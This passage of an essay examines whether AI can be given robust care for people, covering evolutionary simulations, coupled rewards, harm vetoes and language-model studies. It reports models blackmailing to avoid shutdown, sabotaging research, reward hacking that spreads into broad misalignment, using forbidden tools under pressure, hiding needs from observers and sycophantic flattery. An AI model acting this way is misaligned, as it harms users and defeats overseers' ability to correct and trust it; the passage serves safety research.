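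The researchers made infancy harder in three ways while leaving adult life unchanged. Infants got less energy from each plant, failed more often at eating, or failed more often at moving. For each level of difficulty, they ran the simulation 20 times, each for 500,000 time steps.

They also had to rule out accidental feeding of offspring, since infants that can barely move stay near their parents. Selectivity was therefore the share of feeds that went to the feeder's own offspring minus the share of encounters in which an agent faced its own offspring. If 60% of feeds went to offspring but offspring made up 40% of the agents faced, selectivity would be 0.2.

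Parents fed infants more, and more selectively, in worlds where infants could hardly survive alone and a meal extended their lives most. The relationship was fairly loose, with the benefit of being fed accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding (on a logarithmic scale) and 12% of the variation in selectivity. The measure of benefit is also questionable because it compares the lifespans of fed and unfed infants, and an infant that lives longer has more chances to be fed. Better evidence comes from the close link between amount and selectivity, with parents favouring their own young most in the runs with the most feeding.

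Two control experiments showed what this favouritism depended on. In one, agents could still recognise infants but could not tell which were their own. In the other, newborns appeared at random places on the grid. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and how much the agents fed, but random birthplaces weakened it considerably more. Being near the infant therefore mattered more than recognising it as their own, even though the agents had an infallible marker for their offspring. This resembles Hamilton's animal that does well simply by being generous near its home.

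The control populations evolved under the new conditions from the start. A direct test of robust care would be to scatter the infants of parents that had already evolved to feed their young.

These parents are also very simple. Their networks have no memory, so a parent that turns away from its infant retains no information about it. The researchers built in both the feeding action and the marker for offspring, so evolution shaped only when the parents used them.

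Hardship for infants and scarcity for everyone can have opposite effects on parental care. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hunter-gatherer world where the agents are run by language models and newborns usually need food from a parent. Each agent had an instruction about whom to care about, which its offspring inherited. Agents told to care only about relatives still had living descendants at the end of 6 of 8 runs with plentiful food, but in none of 4 runs with scarce food. Agents that cared for whoever returned the favour survived in 3 of those 4. In the baseline world, one parent gave up its own health for its offspring until it could not recover. The runs are too few for the exact counts to mean much, but they show that selection can remove devoted parents.

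### When agents inherit a reward

Animals inherit much of what they find rewarding and then learn how to get it. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) point out in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that the inherited reward can become outdated. Evolution gradually aligns it with what helps genes survive, but what helps them survive keeps changing as other agents evolve. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) describes agents that inherit the weights of their reward function but start with a random network, so they have to learn all their behaviour.

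A programmer can also skip evolution and reward agents directly for what natural selection favours. Abrantes and colleagues did this in two simple worlds, and their agents became better at surviving and reproducing than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for each related set of genes still alive, multiplied by how closely it matches the agent's own. Such an agent's goal would be to spread its genes, which is evidently not the goal of people who use contraception. The agent would care for relatives only because they carry copies of its genes.

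### Making a partner's hunger count

A programmer who wants an agent to help somebody in particular can put that individual's condition into the reward. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, did this with agents that earn rewards by keeping their own energy near a target, as an animal's body does with its temperature. An agent's drive, D, measures how far it is from the target, and any action that reduces the drive earns a reward:

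reward = β × (D before − D after),

where β is a constant that sets the scale.

Their simplest world was based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food. Its partner has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The possessor can eat, which makes its own energy high, or pass the food, which makes its partner's energy high. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

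The researchers compared four possessors. The first knew and cared only about its own energy. The second could also see its partner's energy. The third could not see it, but its partner's drive formed part of its own:

D = D(own) + w × D(partner), with w = 0.5.

The fourth had both the sight and the coupling.

In this world, an agent's drive is 0.051 when its energy is high and 2.996 when it is low. The table shows the coupled possessor's rewards, taking β as 1 and ignoring the chance that an agent's energy runs down during the step.

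| Situation | Action | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the partner is low | Eat | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0 |
| Only the partner is low | Pass | 1.55 | 0.08 | 1.47 |
| Both are low | Eat | 4.49 | 1.55 | 2.94 |
| Both are low | Pass | 4.49 | 3.02 | 1.47 |

If w were zero, the possessor would never gain by passing food. At 0.5, it gains by feeding a hungry partner, but when both are hungry it gains more by feeding itself first. It would feed the partner first only if w were above 1. In this setup, that is roughly what it would take to meet Hinton's demand that AI care more about people than about itself.

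The possessor without coupling rarely passed food, whether or not it could see its partner's energy. Both coupled possessors kept their partners alive. The one that couldn't see its partner's energy passed food very often, even when the partner didn't need it, while the one that could see it passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low.

Yoshida and Man found the same difference between agents with and without coupling in two larger worlds. In the first, one agent had to fetch food and carry it along a corridor to its partner. In the second, both agents moved about freely, but an accident or severe hunger could leave one unable to move until the other fed it. Agents without coupling did not learn to help in either world. In the second world, a coupled agent fetched food for a partner that could not move, and the partner was then able to move again.

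The failure of sight alone to produce help doesn't show that seeing another's need can never lead an agent to help in a richer system. Yoshida and Man had worked out beforehand that eating was always best for the energy of the agent holding the food, so a well-trained uncoupled agent could hardly have done anything else. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, makes this point about a smaller version without learning, in which coupling was the only way the partner's state could affect the agent's choices.

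In Sanyal's version, the possessor helped only under some conditions. With its own energy at 0.55 and its partner's at 0.20, it switched from eating the food to passing it only when the coupling was above about 0.91. In a corridor world, a coupling of 0.25 was enough when living and moving used little energy, but when they used more, even a coupling of 1 produced no help. The possessor also stopped helping when it received a scrambled signal of its partner's energy. Coupled care therefore failed under two of the changes that test whether care is robust, higher energy use and a misleading cue.

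In the experiments so far, the coupled agent received its partner's exact hunger level, which no real carer has. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward expression, five numbers computed from its energy by a fixed formula that both agents shared. The possessor learned to estimate its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same method to its partner. In the corridor, pairs survived for about 2,150 steps with coupling alone and 2,600–2,800 when the possessor also had its partner's expression or estimated energy. With that information but no coupling, they survived for about 350 steps.

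Coupled possessors that had never trained this ability, and so relied on meaningless estimates, still kept their partners alive for over 1,100 steps on average. The researchers could not fully explain why. The method depends on the two agents being alike, so a machine that has never been hungry couldn't learn from its own expressions what a hungry person looks like.

### Why a learner can be indifferent to harm

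Balogh took up Hinton's proposal by asking how a network could learn to care for people before anyone relied on it as a mother. One network, the "mother", trains another, the "child", in a world where people sometimes get thirsty. Someone who asks for water must get it within two steps. The water may be clean or poisoned. At each step the child can give someone water, replace the water, or do its own task for a reward. It can also do a faster version of the task, which gives 1 more reward but uses up the time left to help. Serving the right person clean water earns a token of thanks worth 3.

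If the child is trained only on its own reward, each update depends only on that reward and the child's current weights. Swapping the labels in the researcher's records, so that poisoning someone counts as help and relieving their thirst counts as harm, doesn't change the reward for any action. Every update is therefore the same, and the child ends up with the same weights. Balogh ran this check, and the two children's training matched exactly.

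Such a child is indifferent to people rather than hostile. In one test it left requests unmet at a rate of 0.354 per step, but it poisoned almost nobody because it hardly ever gave anyone water. Like Yoshida and Man's uncoupled possessor, it could see that people were thirsty, but their thirst had no bearing on what it was learning to maximise.

The argument applies only if harm to people leaves the learner's own reward unchanged. A child that earns thanks has a reason to help, at least while the thanks are worth more than its own task. Balogh also notes that the argument doesn't rule out care arising from richer training, and doesn't show that a language model's knowledge of care has no effect.

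### Penalties, weights and vetoes

The obvious remedy is to make harm less rewarding, and Balogh first considered doing so with a fixed penalty. If the child earns 3 for helping and loses 10 for neglecting someone, neglect is more rewarding once the child's own task is worth more than 13. Increasing the penalty to 1,000 only raises that threshold to 1,003.

A multiplicative weight looks stronger, because it shrinks the whole value of a harmful action however large that value is. Take a child whose own task pays 1 per step, and suppose that someone will go thirsty unless it helps now. Helping is worth 3, plus about 31.2 for everything the child can expect to earn later. Carrying on with its task is worth 1, plus a one-off bonus J, plus the same 31.2, all multiplied by a weight g between 0 and 1. The child neglects the person if

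g × (J + 1 + 31.2) > 3 + 31.2.

| Weight g on the harmful action | Bonus above which neglect pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 3,391 |
| 0.000001 | about 34 million |

A large enough bonus can override the weight, whatever its size. A reward that rises at every step is less dangerous than a single large bonus, because a child that stops to help will still earn the higher reward afterwards. The rising reward can override the weight only when g is above about 0.936.

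A veto instead limits which actions the child can choose. A separate part of the network, the measure of acceptability, scores each action from 0 to 1 by its consequences for the person. If any actions score at least 0.5, the child can choose only among those. If none does, it must take one with the highest score. The child's own reward decides only between the remaining actions. Even a reward of a billion for neglect would make no difference, because the child never compares neglect with helping.

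Balogh proves that no fixed penalty or positive multiplier can give this guarantee if the child's own values can grow without limit. If those values are bounded, a penalty can be enough. For example, when every action is worth between −10 and 10 to the child, any penalty above 20 keeps it from choosing harm. Yoshida and Man's coupled reward therefore looks better than a weight usually would, because the possessor's gain from eating is also bounded. A meal can reduce its own drive by 2.94 at most, so any w above 1 makes relieving a hungry partner the better choice at that step.

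A correct measure was not enough without the veto. In one test, three of five children still poisoned people because habits from earlier training persisted, although their measures graded poisoning correctly. The veto also depends on the quality of the measure. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the child spends one step on its own task, it harms nobody immediately, but it must then either poison the person or let them go thirsty. The measure therefore has to grade an action by the worst harm that the child could no longer be sure of avoiding afterwards. In a comparison from 162 starting points, a veto based only on immediate harm led to 18 avoidable failures, and one that also accounted for later harm led to none.

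This protection made the child do considerably worse on its own task. With a reward of 60 per step, children under the forward-looking veto earned about 23 on average in the comparison's short episodes, compared with about 69 for a child with no veto.

### Errors that good behaviour hides

The child learns its measure from the mother network, so errors in that network can affect what the child learns. At first, Balogh trained the mother network only on the situations and actions that came up in the child's current behaviour. Its error was about one in a million on those cases, but 13–27% across all possible combinations of situation and action.

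If the simulated child never gives anyone poisoned water, the mother's grade for that action is never tested. The grade can be badly wrong without affecting the measured error until the child's behaviour changes. Balogh fixed this by also training the mother on actions the child hadn't chosen, which is easy in a world with a few hundred combinations.

Whether the child learned also depended on how the mother intervened. When she simply corrected its mistakes, the person got water but the child did not learn, because she was doing its work. It learned when she ended its turn without a reward and then gave the water herself. But this strict mother also got in the way of the child's own reward. Balogh gave some children a switch that turned her off, and they had reason to use it whenever helping earned less than about 82% of what a step of their own task did. With thanks worth 3 and the task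 worth 6, all the strictly taught children switched her off frequently.

### Whether the child's care lasted

In the main test, Balogh trained the child with two people until its measure was accurate enough, then removed the mother. The child moved to a world with four people and a new way of asking for water. Its own reward rose from 2 to 60 per step, and its policy kept learning. In all five runs, harm stayed at 0.0118 per step, the lowest level possible because some situations offered no harmless choice.

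The new people caused no trouble because the measure used roles instead of names. An earlier child, which had learned to look after Anna and Béla, failed a third person, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases. Balogh replaced the names with 27 roles, which record things like whether someone needs help, how much time is left and whether the water is clean. The same roles cover any number of people.

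Balogh then tested later learning by adding a false teacher that graded every action as perfectly acceptable. The correct grade for letting someone go thirsty is 0.2. If a fraction f of the teaching comes from the false teacher, the learned grade moves towards

(1 − f) × 0.2 + f × 1 = 0.2 + 0.8f,

which reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375. At 25% and 35%, the child's decisions did not change. At 40% to 55%, the guarantee failed within 11 to 27 updates, but wrong choices became noticeable only 129 to 535 updates after that, once the child had discovered that neglect was now possible and paid better. Anyone monitoring its behaviour in the meantime would have thought that its care was intact.

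In another test, Balogh let the child hide a person's need from the observer, like the mother who shuts the door on a crying baby. A child that had learned from the observer's reports hid the need on nearly every step, and harm rose to 22 times the unavoidable level while the reports showed none. A child that had learned from the person's actual condition hid the need only when doing so harmed nobody. It treated a request that vanished without anyone getting water as a failure, much as a caring parent finds a sick baby's silence odd. This safeguard would fail if the child could also fake the relief.

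Balogh also tried protecting the measure while later training changed the network's internal representation of each situation. The program accepted an update only if the network could still make every required judgement by a set margin. Otherwise, it tried a smaller update or made no change. Three networks kept all their judgements this way, though the program rejected 72 of the 120 updates for one of them.

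An earlier test failed to meet the criteria Balogh had set in advance. It scored only immediate consequences, and one child in five went on letting people go thirsty when it could have helped. Two of the criteria were also badly chosen, including one that required less harm than was possible in that world.

The guarantees hold only if the child predicts the consequences of its actions correctly, people have defined harm correctly, the roles include every distinction that matters, and nothing alters the veto or the rule for updating the measure. Small changes to the world can make the roles incomplete. When two people could be thirsty at once, or the water could run out, the old measure permitted actions that led to avoidable harm. The method also preserves wrong judgements as well as right ones. Balogh did not test a child more capable than its mother, which is the case Hinton worries about.

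### Comparing the three sources of care

The more the researchers specified in advance, the stronger the guarantee they could give.

| Source of care | What the researchers specified | What weakened or ended the care |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by outcomes | Energy rules, a feeding action and a marker for offspring | Infants born away from their parents |
| The reward | Whose condition counts, and how much | A scrambled signal; higher energy costs |
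| A veto outside the reward | Every kind of harm and every relevant role | False teaching above 37.5%; situations the roles did not cover |

Taylor-Davies's simulated parents evolved feeding without anyone having to define an infant's welfare, but no one could choose whom they would feed. Balogh could make that choice and prove that a rising reward would not override it, in a world small enough to list everything that might go wrong. People's needs are much harder to list. The coupled reward is between these two approaches because the programmer has to specify whose hunger matters but can let the agent discover how to relieve it.

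Yoshida and Man's coupled agents also come closest to care-like motivation, because their partner's condition is part of what they are trying to improve. But they act on an estimate of that condition, and an agent that could make its partner look well fed would earn the same reward as one that fed it. The simulated worlds contained no action that would allow this. The reward for Balogh's child agent does not include concern for people, and the agent behaves well because harmful options are unavailable.

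That difference would matter if the agents could rewrite themselves. Hinton expects a caring system to refuse to give up its care. A coupled agent might well refuse, because it would count its partner's future hunger against the change. Balogh's child would have no such reason, as it earned far less with the veto than it could have without it. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto, and assumes in the guarantees that the child cannot remove it.

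## Experiments on language models and observations of their use

People consult chatbots about subjects as different as tax returns and divorce, so developers can't list every possible harm as Balogh did. They can't use Yoshida and Man's method either, because a chatbot has no direct measure of how its user is doing. Developers therefore try to instil concern for people indirectly, through the text a model learns from, people's ratings of its replies, and written accounts of how it should behave. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from experiments in invented situations, where the model can't hurt anyone.

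### How developers try to instil concern

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a network learns to predict human writing. This requires it to learn a good deal about care, because people often write about it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that predicting what a person will say or do next often requires some grasp of their emotional state. But the same writing also includes cruel parents, con men and many stories about machines that turn on their makers, so pretraining teaches a network how carers behave without making it behave like a carer.

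Developers then train the network to play one character, a helpful assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal replies, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Some of these signals measure whether people like a reply, and training on them is called preference training.

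Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also trains them on written principles. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, the company explains that it generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It defines good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with the practical wisdom to apply them, which is very close to care-like motivation. The company keeps a few absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the document to generate training examples and to rank replies.

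Explaining the reason for a rule can help someone recognize when not to follow it. A babysitter told only to keep the front door shut may keep it shut during a fire, while one who knows that the rule is there to protect the children will take them outside. But a model could learn to recite the reasons without acting on them, so researchers need to test whether explanations change its behavior.

### Testing whether reasons help

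In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional office to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. Their three scenarios tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did so 22% of the time.

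They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. They then made a second set, in which the assistant behaved just as well but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values when explaining its choice. In a third set, on a different subject, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

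| Extra training | Size of the set | Rate of giving in |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Examples that also gave reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About the same as the row above |

The result from the advice examples is the most encouraging, because none of them showed the assistant itself being tempted. The model apparently learned something from advising other people that carried over to its own conduct. It also did better than the other versions on a broader check of its behaviour.

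It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. To produce the advice examples, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. When they skipped that step, the rate rose to 19%, but rewriting could have improved the answers in many ways other than adding reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also compared reasons with bare examples, while the constitution's preference is for reasons over rules. A closer test would be to train one model on a list of rules and another on the same rules with explanations.

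The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, none of them written with blackmail in mind, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They think that when safety training hasn't covered a situation, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI in a story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The AI's name makes no difference to the patients who need the research, so this is a failure of robust care.

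*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. The score is weak evidence of good motives in Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 also still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the finished Sonnet 4.5 was too aware of being tested to ever blackmail in this scenario, an example of Hinton's Volkswagen effect. Later models' scores are better evidence, since Anthropic did not train them on those scenarios.

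### What learning to cheat does to a model

Reinforcement learning can also damage a model's concern for people, even when the tasks have nothing to do with people. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with tests that the models could pass without solving the problem. Earning a reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

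The models learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in ways that the team had never rewarded. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) lists cooperating with malicious people, reasoning about harmful goals and sabotaging safety research. The AI researcher Owain Evans said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that Anthropic had also gone beyond invented scenarios and had the model work on real code for safety research, which it tried to sabotage.

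Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to get around the tests, such as ending the program before they ran. They then scored the model for misbehaviour in situations unrelated to programming, including one in which an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse in these situations, while those that never discovered cheating did not.

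*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) uses related experiments to offer part of an explanation for why learning to fool a programming test makes a model more willing to frame a colleague. A network trained on one kind of bad behaviour could learn to be bad only in that setting or in general. The general solution fitted the training data with less error and held up better when researchers disturbed the network slightly. To get the narrow solution, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's other behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found that bad behaviour spread beyond the training task under a range of conditions, and that this didn't require programming tasks or any one training method.

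The most effective remedy in Anthropic's study was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the broader misbehaviour mostly did not appear. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting, and it also worked for Jose and Stastny. It is a bit like telling a child that taking other people's cards is part of the game, so that the child doesn't come to see itself as a thief.

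The two groups of models earned rewards for the same kind of cheating, but only one became broadly misaligned. The effect of outcome-based selection on a model therefore depends on what the model had read when it earned the reward, as well as on the behaviour rewarded. Developers can control what a model reads, which gives them a way to influence its motives that has no equivalent in natural selection.

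The remedy may be less complete than it looks. Jose and Stastny note that a team at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from it in other models. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time when the prompt included a hint that invited it, and hardly ever once the researchers removed the hint. This result is reassuring only if later prompts contain no similar hint. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), a research digest, lists inoculation prompting among three remedies that suppress broad misalignment on standard tests. But according to the full title of *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can hide the problem "behind contextual triggers".

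Narrow training in good conduct may similarly improve conduct generally. Qureshi, who summarised the interview with Evans, mentions this possibility, called "emergent alignment". The result with advice on users' dilemmas looks like an example.

### Behaviour under pressure

Hunger can make a virgin mouse attack pups she would tolerate when fed. A model's behaviour in calm conditions may likewise be a poor guide to its behaviour under strain. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 12 models jobs in simulated workplaces. For each job, the model had two software tools that could supposedly finish the work. The instructions allowed one, forbade the other and described the harm the forbidden tool would do.

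The permitted tool never worked. Even correct use produced an error message that attributed the failure to a fault elsewhere in the system. The model could keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. Meanwhile, it received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. Depending on the run, these concerned deadlines, financial losses, a threat to replace the model, a chance to gain more power, shortages of computing resources or a lack of supervision.

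| Model | Used the forbidden tool before any pressure | Used it by the end | Used it by the end when its name sounded harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

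Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had indistinguishable results before the pressure began, but by the end Gemini 2.0 Flash had used the forbidden tool more than six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4. More capable models were not noticeably safer.

The last column shows the effect of a proxy cue. The researchers changed only the forbidden tool's name, for instance from one about forcing an "escalation" of access privileges to one about enabling direct access. The tool did the same thing, and the instructions still forbade it by name and described the harm. Yet o4-mini used the renamed tool nearly four times as often, so its restraint must have depended partly on an alarming word in the original name.

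Part of the rise under pressure may have come from repetition. A model had up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 more after each one, so it had many more opportunities to give in. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had a 3.7% chance of giving in at each of the 13 stages, and the messages had no effect, it would still have done so in

1 − 0.963¹³ ≈ 39%

of the jobs. The actual figure was twice that, so the messages probably did matter for this model. But an animal that meets a pup 13 times also has more chances to attack it than one that meets a pup once, and a fair comparison would give both groups the same number of meetings.

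When the researchers asked the models whether they could use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain their failures. It is less clear why they used the tool anyway. The models most often wrote that the job required it, and many mentioned the pressure, but these explanations are also text that the models have learned to produce, and they may not give the real cause. The benchmark measures whether a model obeys a prohibition when obeying means failing at its job. That is related to concern for the people at risk, but a model could obey without any such concern.

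Developers have since replaced all these models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in simulations designed to bring out failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, they report that many of these models overrode people's instructions, mostly openly, when an experiment seemed to threaten an AI system's welfare. If that was care, it was for an AI system, whereas Hinton wants AI to care for people.

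Failures can also occur without any pressure. Qureshi describes an experiment in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who mentioned they might invest in Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI. Someone who relied on the lower estimate could lose savings without seeing any sign of bias.

### Desperation inside a model

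All the pressure in *PropensityBench* reached the models as text. Sofroniew and colleagues examined what such text does inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and recorded the activity of its network on those stories. They then worked out a pattern for each emotion, which for desperation was roughly

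desperate pattern = average activity for desperate stories − average activity for all the emotions.

They could then measure how strongly this pattern appeared during other tasks. When Sonnet 4.5 worked on programming tests it could pass only by cheating, the pattern grew stronger with repeated failures and faded once a cheat worked. It also appeared when the model wrote that it had used much of its token budget before finishing a task.

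To find out whether the pattern affected behaviour, they added it artificially, which researchers call steering:

new activity = old activity + strength × typical size of activity × pattern.

At a strength of 0.05, the addition is 5% as large as the network's typical activity. A negative strength suppresses the pattern. Raising the strength of the desperation pattern from −0.1 to +0.1 increased cheating on the impossible tests from about 5% to 70%. Over the same range, steering towards calm reduced cheating from about 65% to 10%.

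The results for blackmail were similar. Without steering, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed 22% of the time in one scenario. With desperation at +0.05 it did so 72% of the time, and at −0.05 it never did. Steering towards either sadness or happiness made blackmail less common, so unpleasant emotion in general doesn't explain the effect of desperation. Suppressing nervousness made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed fewer moral doubts.

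When the researchers strengthened the model's desperation, it cheated more, but its written reasoning could still look calm. A supervisor who checked only for frantic language could have missed the change.

Steering towards love is even more relevant to Hinton's proposal. In one test, a user said that their paintings predicted the future and that they were now afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model suggested coincidence and selective memory as explanations, and said the fear was worth discussing with someone. When researchers strengthened the loving pattern, the model called the art "a profound gift" and encouraged the user to paint more hopeful scenes. When they suppressed the pattern, the model was blunter but still honest. The added warmth made the model less helpful, because the frightened user needed to hear that the paintings were not causing or predicting anything.

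Like an animal's hunger or stress, these patterns change with circumstances and alter how the system treats others. The steering experiments resemble those in which researchers use light to make neurons fire, and they have the same weakness, since the added activity may be stronger than any that arises naturally.

The emotion patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found differ greatly from hunger in a mouse, though. A hungry mouse lacks food and stays hungry until she eats, even if nothing reminds her of food. A language model has no body that can run short of anything. Its emotion patterns mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words and can disappear a sentence later, although the model can look back at earlier text and activate them again. The same pattern also represents desperation whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story, whereas a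 mouse does not become hungry because another mouse is.

The model also learned these patterns from human writing, in which desperate people often do desperate things. Its behaviour may therefore follow what people have written about desperation, without an underlying need like the one behind a mouse's hunger. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment from the Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether such findings can teach us about emotion in brains. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. Work on robust care can leave that question open, because the patterns changed what the model did to people in the scenarios.

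### Whether later training undoes good behaviour

Companies usually keep training a model after it behaves well, and the new skills and data they add could weaken what it learned earlier. Even data in which a developer finds nothing obviously wrong might do this. Jose and Stastny list training on aesthetic preferences, which Anders Woodruff reported in 2025, among the kinds of narrow training that have made models misaligned more broadly.

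Jose and Stastny tried to protect a model before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents they had written, which presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. Much the same message had worked as an inoculation prompt. The training seemed to succeed, since the model described reward hacking favorably and continued to do so when the researchers argued with it.

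Jose and Stastny then taught the model to cheat, and it became more misaligned than models with no protection. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores in separate runs were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the unprotected models. They suspect that the documents had strengthened an association between cheating and bad behaviour that the model already had from pretraining.

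The researchers checked that documents could influence later learning at all by using another set, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. The model didn't already make that link. After training on these documents and learning to cheat, it judged actions by their consequences much more often in its moral answers. Documents could apparently create a new association more easily than they could break an old one. The experiment used one model and a fairly small amount of text, and a company could use far more. Still, the result is a warning against relying on interviews with a model, because this model's stated attitude held up under hostile questioning but did not predict how later training would change it.

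Other evidence on whether good behaviour lasts is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite March 2026 work by OpenAI researchers, who found that the benefits of training on documents about well-behaved AI often disappeared after further training and in more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning and that the model's behaviour kept improving. The quality of the documents or the content of the later training could explain the difference. Anthropic acknowledged in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) that it had not tested whether another set of improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

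### When users' approval stands in for their welfare

The clearest case of sycophancy (pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests) outside the laboratory began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

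OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has a weight of w in the total reward and quality has the rest, then

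honest reply = 0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w = 0.9 − 0.3w

flattering reply = 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w.

The honest reply scores higher when w is below about 0.57. Above that, training favours flattery, although neither reply has changed and nobody has decided that flattery is good.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results. The users' approval was a poor check because OpenAI had trained the model to win that kind of approval. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive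 but disingenuous".

Approval served here as a proxy for having helped someone, much as a reed warbler uses its chicks' rate of calling to judge how hungry they are. Approval is a reasonable proxy when someone wants a recipe, because people soon give a bad recipe a thumbs-down. It works much less well when someone is ill, deluded or furious, because that person may be most grateful for the most harmful reply.

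We can't tell from this episode what goal GPT-4o had, if any. It might have learned to seek approval or just developed a habit of agreeing, and users' clicks would have been the same in either case. The episode is also weaker evidence about causes than the experiments are, because OpenAI made several changes at once to a product in use.

There is even less evidence about users in distress. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy responded to a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill about people whose mental health worsened after they asked a chatbot questions. Such reports show that a conversation can accompany a breakdown, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus when it made the update.

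## Whether conclusions about evolved care carry over to trained AI

The biology of care can guide developers only where behavior in animals and AI has similar causes. A hungry virgin mouse may attack a pup, and a language model under pressure may use a forbidden tool, but these similar failures can have quite different causes. People who have thought about this disagree about what evolution achieved when it produced caring parents, and about how closely training resembles evolution.

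### The hopeful argument

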